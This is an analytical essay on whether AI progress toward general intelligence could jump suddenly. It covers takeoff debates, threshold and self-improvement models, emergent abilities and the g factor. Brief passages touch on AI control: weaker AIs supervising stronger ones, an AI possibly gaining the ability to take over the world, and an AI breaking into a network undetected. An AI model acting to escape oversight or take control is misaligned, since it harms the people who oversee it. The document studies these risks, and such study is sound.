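# Does the nature of intelligence give reason to expect a sudden jump in AI progress?

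## What does it mean to predict a discontinuity, and what makes an argument for one conceptual?

In forecasts of artificial intelligence, a discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress, or in its growth rate, well above the earlier trend. Some researchers predict one on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Their case rests partly on data, such as the record of other technologies or the evolution of the human brain, and partly on conceptual arguments, which start from what intelligence is, or must involve, and infer the shape of progress from that. For example, if general intelligence (the ability to learn and solve problems across very different domains) barely works until the last component is in place, AI could go from mediocre to formidable in a step or two. Critics reply that such accounts of intelligence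 are too vague to support a forecast, or that they suggest very rapid growth without a jump.

### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

Growth can be rapid without a jump. Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 10 in year 1, and consider four ways it could go from there.

| Year | Steady exponential | Smooth acceleration | Step in level | Step in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
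| 2 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 640 | 160 |
| 5 | 160 | 30 | 1,280 | 640 |
| 6 | 320 | 60 | 2,560 | 2,560 |

The steady exponential doubles every year. The smoothly accelerating index equals 60 divided by the number of years left until year 7, so its annual growth climbs from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The formula gives infinity in year 7, so the index must depart from it before then. Until it does, this is fast continuous progress, because every value follows the same rule and a forecaster who knew that rule in year 3 would have predicted year 6 exactly.

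In the step in level, the index doubles every year except between years 3 and 4, when a single advance multiplies it by 16, to 640. The old trend would have reached 640 in year 7, so the advance puts the index three years ahead of that trend, and doubling then resumes. In the step in rate, the index quadruples every year after year 3 instead of doubling. It is one year ahead of the old trend in year 4, two years ahead in year 5 and three in year 6. Both columns reach 2,560 in year 6, but in year 4 the index is 640 in the first case and 160 in the second.

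Whether progress is discontinuous is a separate question from how fast it is. An index that grows tenfold every year has no discontinuity, while one that grows 1% a year and then 16% in a single year has jumped by fifteen years' worth of progress at its earlier rate, though hardly anyone would notice. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though each spot on it is barely higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away. The post discusses a fast but continuous forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimates that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

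The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between speed and continuity. Writers use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and for years they often used "fast takeoff" to mean a discontinuous one and "slow takeoff" to mean a continuous one. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, now treats speed and continuity as separate questions in its textbook.

### Three definitions

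In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the research group AI Impacts gives the definition that is easiest to apply to a graph. It counts a discontinuity when a particular advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level that past progress would predict. It measures the jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. The group is most interested in jumps of more than about ten years, which it finds are rare. It excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something, because even a trivial change of this kind would count as infinitely many years of progress. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one.

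Computer chess has unusually good records, but the size, date and apparent cause of a jump in progress still depended on which ratings were used and how they were analysed. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs using thousands of games between them. AI Impacts first found a jump in these ratings in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of progress. Its later analysis of the same ratings, *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), assumed a straight-line trend and found a four-year jump in 2008. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer just as a new version of Rybka, a strong program, entered the list. Two other rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, though by less, so AI Impacts attributed the jump partly to the faster computer and partly to better software.

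Much of the argument about takeoff uses a different test, which is whether AI will enter a new growth mode. A new mode would appear as a step in what AI can do or in how quickly that increases. A single accelerating curve fails this test however steep it gets. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defended continuity in roughly this sense. He expects AI to speed up the hyperbolic growth that the world economy already shows, with no break in the level or the rate. The chess jump would probably fail the test too, since ratings went back to climbing much as before. The step in rate in the table above passes easily, but it looks minor in year 4 when measured in years of past progress, because it is then only one year ahead.

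The third definition comes from Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project that maps disagreements about advanced AI into a probabilistic model. Its *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) defines a discontinuity as a "phase change" in which capabilities improve greatly in a short time, much faster than the earlier trend would imply, though the curve need not be mathematically discontinuous. The jump would come around the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, the project's near-equivalent of AGI, and could take AI either up to that level or from there to a much higher one. MTAIR excludes growth that comes from AI improving AI, which it treats separately as an intelligence explosion, so a discontinuity and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other.

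All three definitions compare what happens with a trend, which someone has to choose. AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement to do this. In the accelerating series described earlier, a forecaster who saw 10, 12 and 15 and assumed constant percentage growth would expect about 28 in year 6, but the index reaches 60. Whether that is a break from the trend or a continuation of it depends on which curve the forecaster used as the trend.

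### What one measures, and over how long

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. AI Impacts agrees that they were discontinuous in explosive power per unit of mass, but finds it far from obvious that they were discontinuous in cost-effectiveness, because the first bombs were enormously expensive. Narrow measures also jump more readily than broad ones. When a new scooter model appears, miles travelled per dollar will jump for that brand, jump less for scooters in general, and hardly change for transport as a whole. A prediction that AI progress will be discontinuous is therefore very vague unless it specifies a measure, preferably one that people were already trying to improve.

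Whether a change looks discontinuous depends just as much on the time scale. Gross world product over the last ten thousand years fits a hyperbolic curve fairly well, so one can call its growth continuous. But on a plot with one point per millennium, the Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden jump. Someone living through it would have seen particular inventions arrive while most of the economy changed by a few per cent a year.

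The two sides can agree on how an AI's abilities grew and still disagree about whether anything sudden happened, because gradual gains in ability can have sudden effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, and his co-author Nate Soares grant that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view, but say it looks jumpy from others. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they note that the length of task AIs can complete has followed a roughly exponential curve. But AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol startled the world, although researchers could afterwards draw a graph showing that Go programs had been improving. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was on some graphs only a modest gain over its competitors, yet AI became qualitatively more useful.

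Christiano prefers to measure AI progress by its effect on the economy. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval, which would mean that AI had transformed the economy before the most explosive phase began. This prediction can be checked, but economic output also depends on regulation, habits and how long firms take to adopt new technology, so a sudden jump in AI's abilities could produce a gradual rise in output.

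Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that there will be no large jumps in capability "given continuous inputs in the form of computation and R&D effort". This assumption is about inputs rather than time, so a company could multiply its computing power by a hundred overnight and have a much better AI the next morning without violating it. The paper also says that AI could automate research and set off accelerating growth, so its planning assumptions allow for progress that is both fast and continuous.

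### How the debate got here

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Good also made a less famous guess that bears more directly on whether progress would jump. He thought it uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary human intellect, but fairly probable that, if someone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one by doubling the spending. If he was right, AI would pass through the human level quickly, with or without an intelligence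 explosion.

In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky remarked that many people had gone on to question Good's "unquestionably". By then he had spent years defending a version of Good's claim. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs would improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson argued that progress would be more gradual. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* relied mainly on recursive self-improvement, but it also cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a hint that general intelligence has a built-in critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He called this only a light suggestion and conceded that it might not apply to AIs built by programmers.

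The modern case for continuity dates from 24 February 2018, when Christiano's essay and Katja Grace's announcement of the AI Impacts collection both appeared. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that AGI would already transform the world. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, complained that years of debate had changed few minds. She found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden local takeoff substantial probability, and she suspected she was missing something.

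Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds directly at the end of 2021. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff but still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the exchange. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes both men as expecting an intelligence explosion eventually, with only Yudkowsky expecting a separate discontinuity around human-level AI. It describes Hanson as expecting neither, but still expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the period before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, and whether the world will already look very different by then.

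### Sorting the arguments

The history of technology mostly favours continuity in AI progress, because a typical invention combines many small innovations and still works fairly well without some of them. Nuclear weapons and a few other cases are exceptions. Human evolution seems to favour a jump, since a modest change in brains preceded an enormous change in what the species could do. Some reply that evolution did not select for science or engineering until late, if ever. In machine learning, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work in which a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows over six orders of magnitude, but some people see a discontinuity in AlphaZero, a single system that learned several board games.

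Once these are set aside, there remains the idea that intelligence itself is the sort of thing that arrives suddenly. This is the hardest part to judge, because judging it amounts to predicting how AGI will work before anyone has built it. Four claims carry most of the weight:

- General intelligence is one property, so whatever raises it raises ability at nearly everything together.
- Generality is all-or-nothing: a system has it or lacks it, and a half-general system is not available as a stepping stone.
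- Intelligence has a simple core, a compact algorithm or a handful of insights, and whoever finds it gets most of the gain at once.
- Intelligence works only when every part is in place, so adding the one missing part to an otherwise complete system produces a large leap.

More data may not settle conceptual disagreements about discontinuities. For example, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that AGI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, including common-sense understanding of language, learning that accumulates, and the ability to manage one's own mental activity by deciding what to think about next. If an AI had all of these abilities but was bad at the last one, Christiano's position implies that it would be a somewhat inferior AGI and already very useful. On Yudkowsky's "last gear" view, it could be far less capable than a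 complete AGI. Both can accept the same benchmark results for today's systems, because they disagree about how the abilities fit together in a system that does not exist.

Proponents have not always explained the reasoning behind their arguments. AI Impacts lists the claim that AGI is unusually unlikely to come in working but low-quality varieties, but says it does not understand the basis for the claim well enough to relay it. Christiano's own list includes the arguments that AGI depends on a secret ingredient and that understanding is inherently discontinuous, and he responds to both by asking "why?" The question is fair, but not having heard a good answer is weaker evidence against the arguments than a bad answer would be.

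### Why the answer matters

The answer matters most to those who hope to use AI to control stronger AI. Researchers in scalable oversight, the field that *Confirmation bias* (2025) belongs to, look for ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses a nested form, in which a trusted weak AI helps to align a stronger one, which then helps to align one stronger still. The chance of success depends on the number of steps and the gap in ability at each step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on a similar process, which it calls bootstrapping, for the period when automated researchers have overtaken human ones.

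Such a chain needs intermediate AIs, but they don't have to be years apart. If ability rises steeply but still passes through every level, each system can in principle supervise the next, as long as people allow time for this supervision. After a jump, the best available supervisor may be far less capable than the system it has to check, and the designers would have to get the stronger system right without help from an intermediate AI.

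Whether a company expects a discontinuity also affects how it releases its systems. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that it used to regard AGI as a single discontinuous moment and now regards it as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On the earlier view, it could prepare for that moment only by treating current systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant, which it says is why it at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now thinks that releasing products helps, because it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, calls this account of the pace of development confusing and asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean. OpenAI should explain this, since it bases its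 release policy on a word whose meaning depends heavily on the choice of measure.

A jump would also make it easier for one group to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, which is one of AI Impacts' reasons for studying the question. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a sudden takeoff is decently likely, but that their argument about the danger of superintelligence does not depend on one. It requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass us. They think the possibility of thresholds matters for when to act, because people who wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task may have very little time left.

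## Can a smooth cause produce a sudden effect?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's effects can be sudden even if nothing inside it jumps, because a small change in some quantity can make a large difference as it passes a critical value. They call this a threshold effect. Their main illustration in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* is a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Adding uranium to a pile raises k smoothly. The reaction peters out if k is below 1 and runs away if k is above 1, even though individual neutrons behave the same way in both cases.

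If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When k is 1.01, the sum has no limit, and the reaction grows until something stops it.

The reaction grows slowly from one generation to the next, though. With k at 1.01, one neutron has become only 2.7 after 100 generations, and reaching a million takes nearly 1,400. That is about 1.4 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, and about 116 years if it lasts a month. Crossing the threshold determines whether the growth ends, but the speed of growth depends on how far k is above 1 and how long a generation lasts.

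Someone who saw the total rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as they added uranium to a pile could also estimate how much more would make it critical, because physicists know which quantity matters and how it behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody understands intelligence this well, so nobody can tell how close today's AIs are to a threshold. Their main reason for believing there is a threshold is the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

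Alan Turing (1950) had already applied the analogy to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He compared an idea presented to a mind with a neutron entering an atomic pile. In most human minds, he thought, an idea gives rise on average to less than one further idea, but in a few it sets off a whole theory. He considered animals' minds clearly subcritical, and asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. His threshold falls within the human range, so most people are on the same side of it as animals. Yudkowsky and Soares would not put the threshold there. Turing described the analogy as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

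The chain reaction is a separate matter from how far nuclear weapons surpassed earlier explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that this leap had little to do with critical mass and came from the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source in between. Even if bombs had improved gradually from the discovery of fission in 1938, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The analogy with a pile is therefore about how one AI, or one chain of AIs, might behave after a certain point, and it gives no reason to think that AI as a technology will arrive as abruptly as the atomic bomb did.

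### Does self-improvement supply a threshold?

Yudkowsky and Soares note that feedback loops are a common cause of threshold effects, and the obvious loop in AI is recursive self-improvement. Here k would be how much further improvement each unit of AI improvement leads to.

Good's argument implies very fast progress once machines surpass people, but it leaves open what happens before that. Progress has to speed up before then, but it could do so steadily. For self-improvement to cause a jump by itself, AI would have to go abruptly from useless to very good at AI research, and this is not how things have gone. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists ways AI has already contributed to its own development. In 2016 it found better algorithms for training neural networks, in 2022 it found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and it now helps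 to write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. If weak AI speeds up research a little and better AI speeds it up a little more, the acceleration begins well before AI reaches the human level, and AI gets there sooner. Anyone who expects a discontinuity from self-improvement needs a further reason, such as an ability that is essential to AI research and that AI will acquire suddenly.

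This argument does not rule out a threshold, because a nuclear pile slightly below critical also multiplies neutrons. Suppose AI development proceeds in rounds. In each round, human researchers contribute one unit of improvement, and AI contributes k units for every unit made in the previous round.

| Round | Improvement in that round if k = 0.99 | Improvement in that round if k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
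| 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 63 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 million |

With k at 0.99, progress eventually levels off at a hundred times what people could do alone, while with k at 1.01 it keeps growing. The two cases are still hard to tell apart in round 10, when AI already makes about nine-tenths of the improvement in both. The difference eventually becomes enormous, but progress doesn't jump in any round. A jump would require k to rise suddenly from well below 1 to well above it, or the rounds to become very short.

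AI Impacts agrees that this kind of feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only slightly faster than the last, though it could feel like one if growth became fast enough soon enough. Its main objection is that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast or far enough to dominate anything. It would take the argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect this loop to be exceptional, or if quantitative models of the relevant variables suggested very fast growth.

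### Does each improvement pay for the next?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument as explicit premises. He imagines a sequence of AIs, each designed by the one before and significantly more intelligent than it. The sequence reaches superintelligence if any gain in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate gain in its ability to design other intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. For example, if each AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers acknowledges that returns might diminish, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

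The thesis does not have to hold forever, since a hundred generations or so might be enough. Chalmers also thinks the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability could drive the process if large enough gains in it also brought gains in other abilities people care about. His evidence that returns won't diminish is much thinner. He thinks a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain even larger. He gives the example of Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

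Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's Turing example is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns would stay high through a long process of self-improvement. The example also switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were arguably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything at all. These objections seem right to the extent that the example was meant as evidence, and Chalmers offers little else to support the thesis.

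Thorstad gives several reasons to expect returns to fall. He thinks growth that accelerates over many orders of magnitude is so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Ideas also get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, from 1971 to 2014 by devoting vastly more labour and money to research as it became eighteen times less productive. Replacing human researchers with AIs would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

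Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, it still runs only ten times faster. Self-improvement would likewise be held back if it needed new factories and power stations, which take years to build. He adds that physical limits will eventually slow any route to better AI, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tests.

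Most of these points are about how far an explosion could go, and are compatible with one starting. Economic models of self-improvement already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. An explosion depends on whether better AI adds research effort quickly enough to compensate.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure this for an explosion driven by software alone, with fixed numbers of human researchers and computers. In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of AI research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the effective number of automated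 researchers does not grow.

He calculates a return for each kind of improvement. The efficiency return is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. An explosion happens if and only if the smaller return is above 1, because each doubling of research effort then produces more than enough improvement to double it again.

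Tadepalli estimates that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research effort, measured mainly by the number of staff at AI companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. His capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, based on growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, after removing the part due to larger computers. He also drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, and in 49% of draws both returns were above 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise one. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent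 an explosion even if both returns were high enough.

This is the kind of quantitative model that AI Impacts wanted, but its estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Even if 1.07 is exactly right, the situation resembles a pile at 1.01. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research, not counting duplicated work, would raise the growth rate by only about 5%. If the smaller return were 0.93, each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 5%. An outside observer would need a long time to tell these two cases apart.

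### How long does a generation last?

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion that satisfies his condition reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Few if any researchers think real AI would do this, but many use equations with this property to describe part of its growth. Ord shows that the property depends on treating the feedback as continuous. An AI needs time to design, train and test its successor, and Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

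If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however large the gains are. Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, for example, while 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity.
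- The gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

For ability to grow without limit in a finite time (a singularity), the time taken by all the generations must add up to a finite total, and their gains in ability must add up without limit. Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total time is finite. There is then a singularity even if the nth generation adds just 1/n to ability, because those gains still add up without limit.

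Ord illustrates this with a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years at first, and AIs take over the work of increasing it. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the AIs, so the next one takes half as long. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

If no generation of chips can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but the sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks. At the end of year four, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, computers are 64 times as fast as they were at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

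Ord thinks something like this is plausible for AI. An AI might redesign the software around it in seconds, but a better training process takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades. He describes an explosion in which growth accelerates as AI shortens the generations. Growth then settles into a faster exponential when the generations can't get much shorter, and levels off as ability approaches some limit. This would be fast continuous progress if the acceleration took fifteen years, but if one company went through it in two months, a graph of AI progress would show a step in the growth rate, like the one in the previous section's table.

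Ord's mathematics also supports Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers's example. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on how returns behave at every level of ability, so measurements over a limited range can't settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Ability would never become infinite if its monthly growth rate kept rising from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, though the first few months might look like the start of a singularity. Progress could also be dangerously fast without a singularity. AI that sped up research tenfold would fit a decade of progress into each year.

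### Jumps that come from the measure

All of this assumes a numerical measure of AI's ability, and the choice of measure can make the same progress look gradual or sudden. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, for instance, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Ord observes that steady growth in Elo can therefore equally well count as exponential growth in playing strength. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go, which relies on Elo ratings to show that progress has been only linear. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps the logarithm of the first.

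Steady improvement can look like a leap when a measure counts only complete success. This could happen on a task with 20 steps, where an AI is equally likely to get each step right and one mistake ruins the result.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right out of 20 | Chance of getting all 20 right | Average number of steps up to the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | 5 |
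| 90% | 18 | 12% | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 20 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 100 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of completing the task rises about seventyfold. If accuracy reached 100%, the last column would go to infinity because the AI had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, not because it had become infinitely intelligent. Ord gives a similar example to show that infinity on a graph can be harmless.

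This question was the subject of a well-known dispute about large language models (LLMs), the systems trained mainly on text that underlie today's leading AI. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that LLMs had "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* quotes their full definition, under which performance stays close to random until a model reaches a critical scale, then rises well above random, and the rise can't be predicted directly by extrapolating from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If abilities arrive this way, a company could train a slightly larger model and find that it can do something important that the previous one couldn't do at all.

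Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage. Many of the tests gave credit only for exactly correct answers, like the 20-step task. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the jumps disappeared when the researchers used a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word).

That explanation does not cover every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss (their average error at predicting text during training) instead of their size. They found that performance on certain tasks rose sharply once the loss fell below a particular level, even on continuous measures.

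*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chance is important too. The researchers compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training. On some tasks, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded changed continuously as models got larger, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. The split itself could appear abruptly, but at sizes well below those at which most models succeeded. The researchers found the same pattern with continuous measures of performance.

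In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it acquires an ability. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to predict the next number. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then shot up between one saved copy and the next. These copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. The timing varied by seed, but larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it.

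The sudden improvement happened when the models learned which earlier parts of the text to pay attention to. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 components from the copy that could do the task and put them into the copy just before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance. These are small models and simple tasks, but the jump can't be an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring, because it appears in the probability of the right answer, which is a continuous measure. It also has an identifiable cause inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claim of emergence by using continuous measures, looking for a cause inside the model, and trying different prompts and subsets of the test.

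The dispute has therefore ended with each side partly right, since some apparent jumps come from the scoring and others are real changes in particular abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that language models improve smoothly on average but that individual abilities can change abruptly, which makes it hard to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. It adds that the mechanism behind a sudden change in behaviour may have developed gradually.

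Jumps in individual abilities don't add up to a jump in general ability if they happen at different times. If an AI learned a hundred equally important skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average score would rise one percentage point at a time. Progress toward AGI would be discontinuous only if many skills arrived together or one skill unlocked many others. Thorstad likewise accepts that emergence is real, but says its defenders need to do more to show that it implies a significant probability of an intelligence explosion.

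### When the threshold is what matters

A jump that depends on the measure can still be important, because sometimes people care about what that measure captures. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island. Similarly, gradual technical progress in AI might lead to a sudden change in its economic value or its ability to take over the world.

AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, because people put more effort into reaching a threshold when they expect a large reward. Suppose guns could fire bullets at only 100 metres per second, and a gun that fired them at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one, and would charge accordingly. The speed of bullets might jump, but value for money would change much less, because buyers would pay much more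 for the better gun. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the thresholds are. If AI developers don't, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, a company could cross one by accident and get a huge gain it had not paid for. Even a slight advantage over humans could lead employers to replace people with AI. But AI Impacts points out that people vary in skill and that AI compares better with them on some tasks than on others, so AI would overtake them at many different points rather than at one threshold that everybody can see coming.

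It also matters whether anyone can correct an AI's mistakes. Suppose the 20-step task is a piece of AI research, the AI's own work takes almost no time, and a person needs a day to fix each error. At 80% accuracy the project takes four days on average, at 90% two, at 95% one, and at 99% about five hours. The time falls in proportion to the error rate, and the AI is already useful at 80%, even though it would almost never finish the project alone at that accuracy. As long as people can fix its mistakes, AI can speed up research well before it can do the whole job, and it doesn't become useful suddenly. The chance of getting every step right matters more when nobody can repair a mistake in time, such as when an AI tries to break into a computer network where one wrong move would set off an alarm.

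## Is general intelligence one thing that can be raised or lowered?

Predicting a jump in intelligence assumes that intelligence is a quantity an AI can have more or less of. But "intelligence" may be just a name for many separate skills, and sudden gains in individual skills would not necessarily add up to a sudden gain overall.

### The g factor

The best-known evidence that general intelligence is a single quantity comes from human test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, g, accounts for this. Researchers estimate g as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum typically captures 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Estimates of g from independently designed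 sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and g predicts success at school and work. Researchers have also found a similar factor in mice.

It is much less clear what g is. It might be a single capacity, such as efficient neural processing, that improves performance on every test. But a theory Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 explains the correlations without one. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, a single factor would capture about 55% of the variation, which is within the range for real people, even though nothing in these imaginary minds corresponds to that factor.

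Even if g has a single cause, it describes differences between people, who all have the same kind of brain. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker, a psychologist who defends g as a measure of human differences, says he thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but this doesn't explain how engines work or help anyone build a "supervehicle". He adds that since the 1970s simple programs have beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits. This is a strong point because it shows that a test can track general ability in people but not in machines.

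The writer Sarah Constantin had asked Pinker why g shouldn't keep its meaning somewhat beyond the human maximum, given that it correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. Aaronson defended the idea of superintelligence differently, writing that a 19th-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one machine to play music, order food and do difficult calculations. Computers do all of these, so abilities that look unrelated can have a common basis. But people know this about computers because they understand how computers work, and g gives no comparable understanding of minds.

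Comparisons between species don't give a single scale of intelligence either. The New Atlantis quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Even if mice differ from one another along one main dimension, there need not be a single dimension that ranks mice, octopuses and AI.

### A formula for general intelligence

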